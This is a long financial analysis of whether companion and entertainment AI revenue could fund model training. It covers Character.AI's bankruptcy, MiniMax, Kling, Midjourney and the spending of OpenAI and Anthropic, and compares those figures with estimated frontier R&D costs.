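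Companies are also likely to spend some of the savings on a better product. While Character.AI was trying to cut costs, it was promoting a feature that animates its characters in video, which generally takes far more computing than text. Competition would also pass much of the savings to users, because rivals' costs fall too. An app that keeps its savings as profit may lose users to one that offers free users longer memory, or to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which also offer free conversation.

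Falling inference prices will probably let most companion apps, especially those with many subscribers, cover the computing costs of text chat. But lower prices alone can't fund a large research budget, because they can save a company at most what it now spends on inference. Character.AI was spending about $84 million a year on inference, more than its annualized August revenue of $64 million.

### Lawsuits or costs?

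In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but didn't say how much each contributed. It faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers and pressure from regulators over age checks. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) argues from the filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

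The accounts support Koebler. Computing and staff pay alone came to about $9.5 million a month, against $5.3 million of revenue. Even with no legal, marketing or other expenses, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month. Legal costs made up at most about half of the operating loss, and probably much less, because that half also included marketing and other expenses. Insurers also reimbursed some of the settlements.

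The effect of the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is harder to assess. The company must have lost some users, but revenue kept growing after the ban began. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports the state attorneys general's claim that minors hold 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts. If minors would have brought in a tenth of revenue, letting them back would have added about $0.6 million a month. They may well have accounted for more than a tenth of the time users spent on the service, but their conversations would have added to computing costs too, and at the average rates every extra hour cost more than it earned.

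Legal trouble probably did the most damage by driving away investors, which Rijo identifies as part of Adams's account. Rijo found in the court motions that Character.AI had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed, enough for roughly seven months at the August rate of loss. Employees had also begun leaving because they doubted that the company would last. High costs and low revenue made it dependent on new investment, and the lawsuits and regulators made that investment hard to find. Without the legal trouble, the company might have survived longer, but it would still have depended on investors' money.

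### The sale

Character.ai's bankruptcy auction ended in early December 2026. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models. The company had been formed less than three weeks earlier with backing from the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, and had opened the bidding at $10 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that its winning bid was worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims.

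Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for the platform equals about six months of revenue at the August rate, or less than five months of computing costs. The price is a poor guide to what a healthy companion app would sell for, because this is a forced sale of a company that had lost most of its staff and faced investigations in several states.

The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31. The buyer says it will keep the platform running, but without the accounts of users under 18. At 2026 rates, the platform will need about a third more revenue, or about a quarter less computing, just to cover its computing bill.

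## Has any company paid for its own models out of companion or entertainment revenue?

Midjourney, which sells an image generator, appears to have paid for its own models with subscription revenue. No companion company seems to have done the same for a language model trained from scratch. The best-documented attempt is by MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. It trains its own general models, and it has published detailed accounts because it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

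### What MiniMax earned from Talkie and Hailuo

In its prospectus, MiniMax breaks down its revenue by product up to September 2025. Xingye is the version of Talkie for mainland China.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | 0.8 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Hailuo | none | 2.3 | 17.5 |
| Other consumer products | none | none | 1.8 |
| Services for businesses and developers | 2.7 | 8.7 | 15.4 |
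| **Total** | **3.5** | **30.5** | **53.4** |
| Gross margin, consumer products | −380% | −8% | 5% |
| Gross margin, business services | 75% | 63% | 69% |

MiniMax's companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, were its main source of revenue for only a short time. In 2023, businesses supplied more than three-quarters of the company's small revenue. The companion apps brought in 64% of revenue in 2024, but by 2025 Hailuo brought in nearly as much as they did.

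Talkie has a large audience that pays little. The two apps averaged 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax, so they earned about 10 cents per user a month. Character.AI earned 44 cents per user in August 2026. Advertising supplied 60% of the two apps' revenue, down from 75% in 2024. About 1.4 million people paid during the nine months, an average of $5.40 each. Hailuo had fewer paying users, 311,000, but they spent an average of $56 each.

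At that pace Talkie and Xingye were earning $25 million a year, about a quarter of what Chai now claims.

### Consumers barely covered the cost of serving them

MiniMax's consumer products brought in 71% of its revenue in those nine months but only 14% of its gross profit, which MiniMax calculates by subtracting direct costs, mostly inference plus some app-store commissions. Consumer products made a gross profit of $1.8 million in the period, after gross losses of $2.9 million in 2023 and $1.8 million in 2024. In total, they had made a gross loss of about $2.9 million by September 2025, so they had covered none of the $450 million that MiniMax spent on R&D between 2022 and that date.

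The margin covers all consumer products together, so Talkie could in principle have been profitable while video, which is expensive to generate, lost money. That seems unlikely for 2024, when Talkie and Xingye brought in 89% of consumer revenue and the margin was still negative.

MiniMax also spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, mainly to win users for its consumer products. That was almost $4 for every dollar those products brought in. It then cut back and relied more on word of mouth, but in the first nine months of 2025 it still spent $36.2 million on promotion, nearly as much as its consumer revenue. Even with no research budget, the consumer business would have lost tens of millions of dollars.

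### Investors paid for the research

MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) update the figures.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer revenue | 0.8 | 21.8 | 53.1 | 42.6 |
| Business revenue | 2.7 | 8.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| Gross profit | −0.9 | 3.7 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| R&D spending | 70.0 | 189.0 | 252.8 | 296.9 |
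| Gross profit as a share of R&D | negative | 2% | 8% | 7% |

Before subtracting inference costs, consumer revenue equaled 21% of R&D spending in 2025 and 14% in the first half of 2026. The share fell even though consumer revenue doubled from a year earlier, because R&D spending grew by 139%.

MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but most of it reflects a rise in the value of preferred shares that investors held before the listing, not money the company spent. Without this and some smaller items, the loss was $251 million, which is a better measure of the gap between its revenue and spending.

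Shareholders and lenders covered the difference. The listing raised about HK$5.5 billion ($710 million), according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax 的中报魔术*, an analysis on a Chinese technology site. In July 2026 the company raised another HK$16 billion ($2 billion) from new shares and convertible bonds. Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026) reports that 80% of this money will go to AI infrastructure and model research. Management put the company's cash at more than $3 billion in August. Asked when MiniMax might make a profit, chief executive Yan Junjie said the industry's priority was still to speed up development, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*.

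Talkie and Xingye run on M2-her, which belongs to the same M2 family as MiniMax's programming models. Still, charging all this research to the consumer products may seem unfair, because MiniMax also builds models for programming and office work, which Talkie's users don't need. A company that sold only Talkie could adapt somebody else's model for far less.

Hailuo is a better candidate for covering the cost of its own model, because it depends on a separate video model. According to 钛媒体, Yan said that text models get about four times the training resources of video models. Training took 79% of R&D spending in the first nine months of 2025. If that share held in early 2026 and video got a fifth of the training spending, training video models cost about $47 million in six months. All of MiniMax's consumer products had revenue of $42.6 million in that time, before the cost of serving users.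 Some of the video research also supports sales to businesses, so Hailuo shouldn't have to pay for all of it, but its subscribers can't have been paying for much of it.

### MiniMax turned to business customers

Businesses and developers supplied 63% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 30% a year earlier. The interim results credit Hailuo for the growth in consumer revenue. Talkie's overseas business was holding steady, according to *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

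Some of MiniMax's "business" revenue comes from individuals. In its interim results, the company attributes part of the growth to individual users who pay for the developer platform, and it told investors before the listing that it couldn't reliably tell a lone developer from a company. But these users are mostly paying for a tool, so their spending doesn't belong with companionship or entertainment revenue.

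Selling to businesses hasn't yet paid for the research either. 虎嗅网 reports that MiniMax's gross margin fell from 33.5% in the second half of 2025 to 17.8% in early 2026, while the company's interim results describe a rise from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9%. If consumer products still had a margin of about 5%, the margin on business services must have fallen to about 25%, from 69% the year before. 虎嗅网 and 钛媒体 both blame low prices. 钛媒体 reports that MiniMax doubled the price of its new M3 text model in June 2026, then permanently halved it about a week later.

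Management also announced annual recurring revenue of more than $800 million in August. According to 虎嗅网, the company calculated that figure by multiplying one week's revenue by 52, so a single good week can inflate it. Second-quarter revenue was about $75 million, or $300 million a year. 虎嗅网 puts the consumer share of the August figure at 20%, which would be about $160 million a year. That is nearly twice the annual rate of consumer revenue in the first half, but only about a quarter of R&D spending at the first-half rate.

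MiniMax has done all this without reaching the frontier in language. Its language model M3 scored 45 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 57. 钛媒体 places M3 in the second tier of Chinese text models. MiniMax's video model H3, however, ranked first in the world for video editing when it came out.

### Why Character.AI stopped training

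Character.AI trained its own models from scratch, but investors paid for the training because subscriptions covered only a small part of the computing bill. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational models at Google, so the company started with stronger research credentials than almost any other consumer company.

In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology, and hired both founders and some of the research staff. Much of the money went to buy out investors. Character.AI said it would rely more on other developers' models, and it later adapted open-weight ones.

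At its August 2026 revenue rate, Character.AI would need 42 years to collect the $2.7 billion price from its users and advertisers. A frontier laboratory would pay that much for the technology and the people behind it because it could use them across many products, whereas a companion app could use them in only one.

Character.AI's product did benefit from the company training its own models. It had designed them to be unusually cheap to serve, and users complained loudly about later replacements. But monthly subscription revenue was more than four times as high in August 2026 as in January 2024, so growth didn't require an in-house model. Companion companies can download capable open-weight models for free, which makes training from scratch hard to justify, because the extra subscribers it brought in would have to pay for the entire research programme.

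A companion company might still be able to pay for its own models, since one with Wrtn's revenue per user would have had much more to spend. But the switch is what one would expect from a company that had to rely on revenue from its users.

### Kling's revenue and Kuaishou's money

Kling, the video generator of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, earns far more than Hailuo. *China’s Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* (Lv, 2025) reported that Kuaishou expected $140 million from Kling in 2025, more than double its original target. Kling's revenue reached 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, and more than 850 million yuan (roughly $125 million) in the second, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026). DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* reports that brokers expected third-quarter revenue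 to be about the same as the second quarter's.

Much of Kling's revenue isn't entertainment spending. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said it came from businesses using the model through its API and from professional creators' subscriptions, according to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026). The model's uses include film, short dramas, advertising and games. People may watch the results for amusement, but the customer is often a studio or an advertiser. Sacra's figures suggest that Kling earns only about $4 a year per registered creator, so a small group of heavy users probably supplies most of the money.

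Kuaishou doesn't appear to publish a separate research budget for Kling, but its own accounts give an idea of the scale:

- The company planned capital spending of 26 billion yuan (about $3.9 billion) for 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025. 每经网 reports that most of it was for computing power for Kling and other large models.
- R&D spending was 5.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, 1.5 billion more than a year earlier. DoNews attributes almost all of the increase to training and computing. The increase alone was larger than Kling's revenue for the quarter.

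Some of that computing serves Kling's customers or supports Kuaishou's other products, so the real gap could be much smaller. Even so, Kuaishou made a net loss in the third quarter and sought outside funding. On October 30, Kling completed a $3 billion investment from outsiders that left Kuaishou with about 68% of the business. DoNews' *快手AI梦醒时分* (2026) interprets the deal as a way to share the costs of computing and research. The deal valued Kling at $18 billion, about 36 times its annual revenue, so the investors were paying for future growth.

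Kling also has to keep up with richer rivals. DoNews reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the competing Seedance video model, plans capital spending nearly eight times Kuaishou's. A video company that relied on subscription revenue would face competitors whose parent companies can lose money on video for years.

### Midjourney paid its own way

Midjourney describes itself as self-funded and has taken no venture capital. Its founder, David Holz, said in the summer of 2022, within months of its opening to the public, that it was already profitable. In their June 2025 copyright complaint against it, Disney and Universal put its 2024 revenue at $300 million. Midjourney publishes no accounts, so its current profit and research budget are unknown to the public. But with no outside investors or parent company, it must have paid for several generations of image models, and later a video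 model, mostly out of subscriptions.

Midjourney has had some advantages over Talkie and Character.AI. Its plans start at $10 a month, and it has mostly not offered free use since 2023, so it doesn't have millions of free users to serve. Making a picture is also a short task, with no long chat history to process. Some subscribers use Midjourney for work, and larger companies have to buy one of the more expensive plans, so not all of the $300 million is spending on entertainment.

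Suno, which generates songs, has similar revenue but has relied on investors. It raised $125 million in 2024 and $250 million in November 2025, when it reported annual revenue of $200 million. In February 2026 its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said annual revenue had reached $300 million from two million paying subscribers, or about $12.50 a month each. Suno hasn't published its training or serving costs, so it's unclear whether subscriptions alone could cover its costs. The investment might be paying for faster growth or legal disputes with record labels rather than making up a shortfall in revenue.

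Copyright claims could be a large cost for all of these companies. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over Hailuo in September 2025, with a maximum claim of $75 million, according to 钛媒体. That's three times what Hailuo was earning in a year at the time. MiniMax has set aside no money to cover the claim.

### The end of the Sora app

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in September 2025. It topped Apple's US app chart within days. A month later Bill Peebles, who led the project, called its economics "completely unsustainable", and OpenAI began selling extra videos to heavy users. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing the app. Appfigures estimated that users had spent only about $2 million in it.

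That figure understates what people paid for Sora, since ChatGPT's more expensive subscriptions included extra use of it. OpenAI also never tried hard to charge for the app, so it isn't a good test of demand. Still, Sora's problem was the opposite of Midjourney's, because OpenAI gave most people free use of a product that was expensive to run, then had better uses for the computing power.

### Image models are much cheaper to train

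Midjourney's success depends partly on making images, because image models cost far less to train than leading language models. Holz told the technology site The Register in 2022 that one attempt to train an image model cost about $50,000, and that a good model might need three to 20 attempts. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image company Stability AI, said the original Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4, then the leading language model, had cost more than $100 million. By these figures, a leading language model cost at least 100 times as much as a good image model.

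Model size explains much of the difference. The cost of training depends mainly on how many weights a model has and how much data it learns from. Stable Diffusion had about one billion weights. MiniMax's M3 has 428 billion, although it uses only some of them at a time. 虎嗅网 still criticises M3 for being far smaller than its Chinese rivals. According to 钛媒体, the next version, M3 Pro, will have about three trillion weights.

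These cost figures are several years old, and both kinds of model have become more expensive since then. Image companies now train larger models and have moved into video, so today's ratio could be quite different. There are no comparable public figures for music, but Suno's finances put a rough ceiling on its training costs. Up to the end of 2025, it can't have spent much more than its revenue plus the $375 million it raised in its two big rounds, and that money also had to pay for staff and serving.

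### Which models this money has paid for

| Company | Own models | Latest revenue | Who covered the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Images, short video | $300 million in 2024 | No known gap |
| Suno | Music | $300 million a year, February 2026 | Investors, if there is one |
| Kling | Video | About $125 million a quarter | Kuaishou, then outside investors |
| MiniMax | Language, video, speech, music | $117 million in the first half of 2026 | Shareholders and lenders |
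| Character.AI | Language, until it turned to open-weight models | $64 million a year, August 2026 | Investors, then Google's licence fee |
| Sora app | Video | About $2 million in total | OpenAI |

Individuals' spending on entertainment has probably paid for good image models, and it may be enough to pay for music models. It has covered part of the cost of video models, along with spending by studios and advertisers. Companion revenue can pay for adapting an open-weight model and, at apps with plenty of subscribers, for running one. So far it hasn't paid for training a general language model from scratch, even one well short of the frontier.

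Rising R&D costs are an obstacle, as well as the size of the market. Midjourney's reported revenue of $300 million was more than MiniMax's R&D budget for 2025, so a company that earned that much from companionship and had low serving costs might have been able to fund a second-tier language-model lab that year. It would have had trouble in 2026, when MiniMax's R&D spending was running at almost $600 million a year.

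## What does it cost to stay at the frontier?

MiniMax now spends almost $600 million a year on research, far less than a leading laboratory. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025 and is probably spending more than twice that in 2026. A single training run costs much less. Companionship revenue can therefore be compared with three very different amounts: the cost of one training run, MiniMax's research budget, and OpenAI's.

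| Bar | Approximate cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One frontier training run | $2 billion, but perhaps half or twice that |
| A leading laboratory's R&D for a year | $20 billion to $50 billion |
| A year's spending by a developer that follows some months behind with open-weight models | $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion |

All three are estimates. Companies publish their accounts late, if at all, and hardly ever say what a run cost.

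### One training run

Researchers estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price of using one chip for an hour. Epoch AI takes the type and number of chips and the length of the run from the developer or from credible press reports. It then calculates how much value the hardware lost during the run and adds the cost of electricity. A simpler method is to use the prices cloud companies charge to rent the same chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* and found that rental prices gave estimates about twice as high on average. They expect rental prices to overstate the true cost, since most developers own their chips or have private deals.

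In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run needed about 350 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips working for almost five months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $700 million. Epoch AI's method would probably give about half that amount.

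Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and frontier training runs seem to have become more expensive since. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so costs rise more slowly, growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run in late 2026 would cost about six times as much as Grok 4's, or $2 billion to $4 billion.

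OpenAI's accounts suggest a somewhat lower figure. In 2025 the company paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for R&D, probably mostly for computing. If final runs made up 9.6% of that, the share Denain and Wu estimated, they cost about $1 billion for all the models OpenAI finished that year. If that amount has since tripled, in line with OpenAI's total spending on computing, the final runs of 2026 cost about $3 billion in total. Longterm Wiki's summary of older work by Epoch AI projects that frontier runs will pass $1 billion only by 2027. An estimate of $2 billion for one run is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on a trend that may not have held. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year after its release. Either the laboratories no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their newest runs, or they have been using more of their computing for other things.

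The rental price also doesn't show how much somebody had to invest beforehand. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A laboratory that rents pays only for the months it uses the machines, but a cloud company will build a data centre only if it expects years of such payments.

### Why most of the computing goes on experiments

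A laboratory can't afford to first test a new idea in a $2 billion training run. Its researchers test changes to the data, model design and training method on small models, then try the best ones at larger sizes. Most ideas fail, and some that work on a small model stop working on a big one.

Together, these tests can cost more than the final run. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 ideas at 2% of the final run's cost each, then tests the ten best at 20% each. The first round costs four times as much as the final run, and the second costs twice as much. The final run would then be about 14% of the total, within the range Denain and Wu found.

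Researchers also use finished models in their work, and this is becoming another large use of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers, valued at what outside customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month. That could make the final training run an even smaller share of R&D spending.

### The $5.6 million model

The most widely quoted cost of a training run is probably the $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The calculation was sound, and DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of building a competitive model from scratch.

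The number leaves out failed runs, researchers' pay, and most of the cost of gathering and preparing data. It also covers renting 2,000 chips for only eight weeks, whereas a company that does research all year needs them all year. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent $183 million, or 33 times DeepSeek's figure, on R&D computing in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of the company's stock-market prospectus.

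Staff can cost as much as chips. Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest parts of the full development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI is a private company, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts. He published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), and the *Financial Times* verified them.

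| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue, mostly running the models | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| R&D | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| General and administrative | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Operating loss | 8.8 | 20.9 |
| Gross profit as a share of R&D | 13% | 29% |

OpenAI's R&D cost more than its entire revenue in both years, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Even without R&D, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025, because running the models, marketing and administration together cost $14.8 billion.

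The payments to Microsoft were 55% of the R&D total. The other $8.6 billion presumably went to researchers' pay, data and other computing suppliers.

The reported net loss for 2025 was much larger, at $38.5 billion. It includes accounting charges from OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, so the operating loss is a better measure of what the business cost to run.

OpenAI's spending has risen sharply in 2026. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay. Costs were therefore about $23.5 billion in three months, more than two-thirds of what OpenAI spent in all of 2025. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a smaller loss for the quarter, $10.9 billion, which probably leaves out share-based pay.

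OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). With $35 billion of expected revenue, its total spending would be roughly $80 billion.

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much of this is R&D, but two rough calculations give similar answers:

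- R&D was 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. The same share of $80 billion would be $45 billion. The same share of third-quarter costs would be $13 billion, or $53 billion a year.
- OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, 62% of its payments to Microsoft were for R&D. The same share would be $31 billion, and last year's $8.6 billion of other R&D costs would bring the total to about $40 billion.

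Both assume the balance between research and serving customers hasn't changed much. If serving customers now takes a larger share of the computing, R&D spending would be lower. A range of $40 billion to $50 billion still seems reasonable for OpenAI.

### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic* both report the company's results through September from an amended version of the prospectus. The computing figures below for the first two quarters are calculated from the growth rates in these two sources.

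| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Computing and infrastructure cost almost $40 billion a year at the latest rate, including both research and serving customers. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60% of the total. At that share, R&D computing would now cost about $24 billion a year. But revenue has grown enormously since then, so serving customers probably takes a larger share of computing now. If research gets only 40%, R&D computing would cost $16 billion. With researchers' pay included, $20 billion is a fair low estimate for a leading laboratory's whole R&D budget.

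Anthropic covers nearly all of its frontier costs from sales. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, before spending on equipment. Its $104 billion net loss in that period is mostly an accounting effect of its rising valuation. So revenue can pay for frontier research, at least for a while, although most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that costs will rise and losses will continue, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

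Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. When Anthropic needed more capacity than it had ordered, it spent $5 billion in one quarter on short-term computing at well above what it usually pays. Ordering too much is also a risk, because Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026, about the same as a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

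A lab funded by companionship revenue would have to make similar promises. Some companion apps have lost a third or more of their revenue in a month, so lenders and suppliers might want the lab to hold a large cash reserve before they agreed.

### What it costs to follow

Some developers aim to be a few months behind the frontier and publish their models' weights. Z.ai and MiniMax are the best documented of these, and Epoch AI sorted the figures in their prospectuses into comparable categories.

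| $ million | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27 | 53 |
| R&D computing | 183 | 142 |
| Inference | 9 | 38 |
| Staff | 72 | 48 |
| Other | 48 | 86 |
| **Total spending** | **312** | **314** |
| Total at a yearly rate | 624 | 419 |

These figures are more than a year old. MiniMax's current R&D budget of almost $600 million is a reasonable minimum for 2026. If Z.ai's total spending has grown as fast as that budget did, it is now about $1.5 billion. On these estimates, a follower's whole budget is roughly as large as the combined revenue of all companion apps, probably about $800 million in 2026.

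The gap in ability is much smaller than the gap in spending. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The lag may be longer in other skills. But OpenAI spent about 30 times as much on R&D in 2025 as Z.ai would have spent in total that year at its early-2025 rate.

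Followers can spend so little partly because they learn from the leading laboratories' papers and models. If those laboratories ran out of money, the followers would have to pay for more of the experiments themselves.

### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

Better chips and training methods make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach every year. The cost of staying at the frontier doesn't fall in the same way, because the leaders spend most of the savings on training better models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a similar pattern in computing generally, where efficiency improves but use grows faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

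OpenAI's plans show how quickly the expected cost of staying at the frontier can change. In February 2026, it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion, but cautions that the two totals may not cover the same things. Still, $856 billion over five years averages $171 billion a year, five times OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

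The laboratories also have strong reasons to stay at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI automate AI research, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Meanwhile, competition pushes prices down. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

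Even if a lab's revenue doubled every year, about as fast as companion apps have been growing, it might not keep up with the cost of frontier AI. OpenAI's R&D spending grew 2.5-fold in 2025. If a lab's revenue just covered its R&D budget, and the budget then grew 2.5-fold each year while revenue doubled, revenue would cover 80% of the budget after one year and 64% after two.

Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This can't continue indefinitely, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories still have some room to increase their share, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced ones together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also calculates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit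 that frontier runs could reach around 2027. Developers would then need more chips for each run to keep increasing training computation at the same pace. Investors may also tire of paying. Dina reports that OpenAI has had to give them more time to join a funding round that it had already scaled back to $20 billion.

These limits would slow the rise in costs, but they wouldn't bring the bar back down to what a follower spends.

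### The bar that counts

Funding frontier AI most plausibly means covering a leading laboratory's annual R&D spending, which is $20 billion to $50 billion in late 2026. Paying only for the final training run would leave most of the research unfunded, and a follower's budget is enough only while somebody else pays for the leading work.

The amount also depends on whether rivals lose their business customers too. If only one laboratory lost them, it would still have to match rivals that had kept theirs. If businesses everywhere stopped buying AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would both lose more than half their revenue and couldn't sustain today's spending for long. The frontier would then advance more slowly and cost less to reach. It's hard to say how much less, because Google and Meta could keep paying for research out of their advertising profits.

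Revenue also has to cover more than R&D. In 2025, OpenAI kept about 43 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct cost of serving customers. At that margin, a laboratory would need $47 billion of revenue to pay for $20 billion of R&D, and $117 billion to pay for $50 billion, before spending anything on marketing or administration.

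## Could all consumer revenue together pay for frontier AI?

OpenAI takes in about $20 billion a year from individuals, roughly 25 times as much as all companion apps together. No other company has disclosed a consumer AI business of that size, so OpenAI is the best test of whether consumers alone could pay for frontier AI. So far they couldn't, because after serving its users and paying for marketing, OpenAI's consumer business would have about $5 billion a year left for research, while a leading laboratory spends $20 billion to $50 billion.

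### OpenAI's move towards business customers

In late 2024, about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. That share was 60% at the start of 2026. In August, Friar told shareholders that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, months earlier than the company had forecast, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion at the time. It reached about $50 billion by the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

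OpenAI's consumer revenue grew 20% in the third quarter while its business revenue doubled, and each now supplies about half of the total, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the total in its title, so consumers paid about $5 billion. Friar's growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of $4.2 billion from consumers and $2.5 billion from businesses. The sum, $6.7 billion, matches OpenAI's reported revenue for that quarter, so the split seems reliable.

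Some of this "consumer" revenue comes from people who use AI for work. ChatGPT Pro, which costs $100 to $500 a month, is for heavy users, many of whom are probably programmers or other professionals who pay for it themselves. If businesses stopped buying AI, some of these people might lose their reason to subscribe, while some employees might start paying for their own subscriptions. The calculation below counts all of this revenue as consumer revenue, which favours the case that frontier AI could be funded without enterprise customers.

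### A hundred million subscribers

孙 reports that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, up 22 million from the second. That is about 8.5% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 5% in earlier estimates.

More subscribers don't necessarily bring in much more money. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would have 122 million consumer subscribers during the year, according to The Information. ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with advertising, costs $8 a month in the United States and about $5 in countries such as India. OpenAI expected Go to grow about 36-fold to 112 million subscribers, while the $20 Plus plan shrank by 80% to about 9 million.

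Those forecasts imply that OpenAI began the year with about 45 million Plus subscribers and 3 million Go subscribers, who together paid around $920 million a month. By the end of the year, the two plans would bring in between $740 million and $1.08 billion a month, depending on how many Go subscribers paid the American price. OpenAI would have two and a half times as many subscribers, but its monthly revenue from them would be somewhere between a fifth lower and a sixth higher. It planned to make up the difference by showing advertisements to more people.

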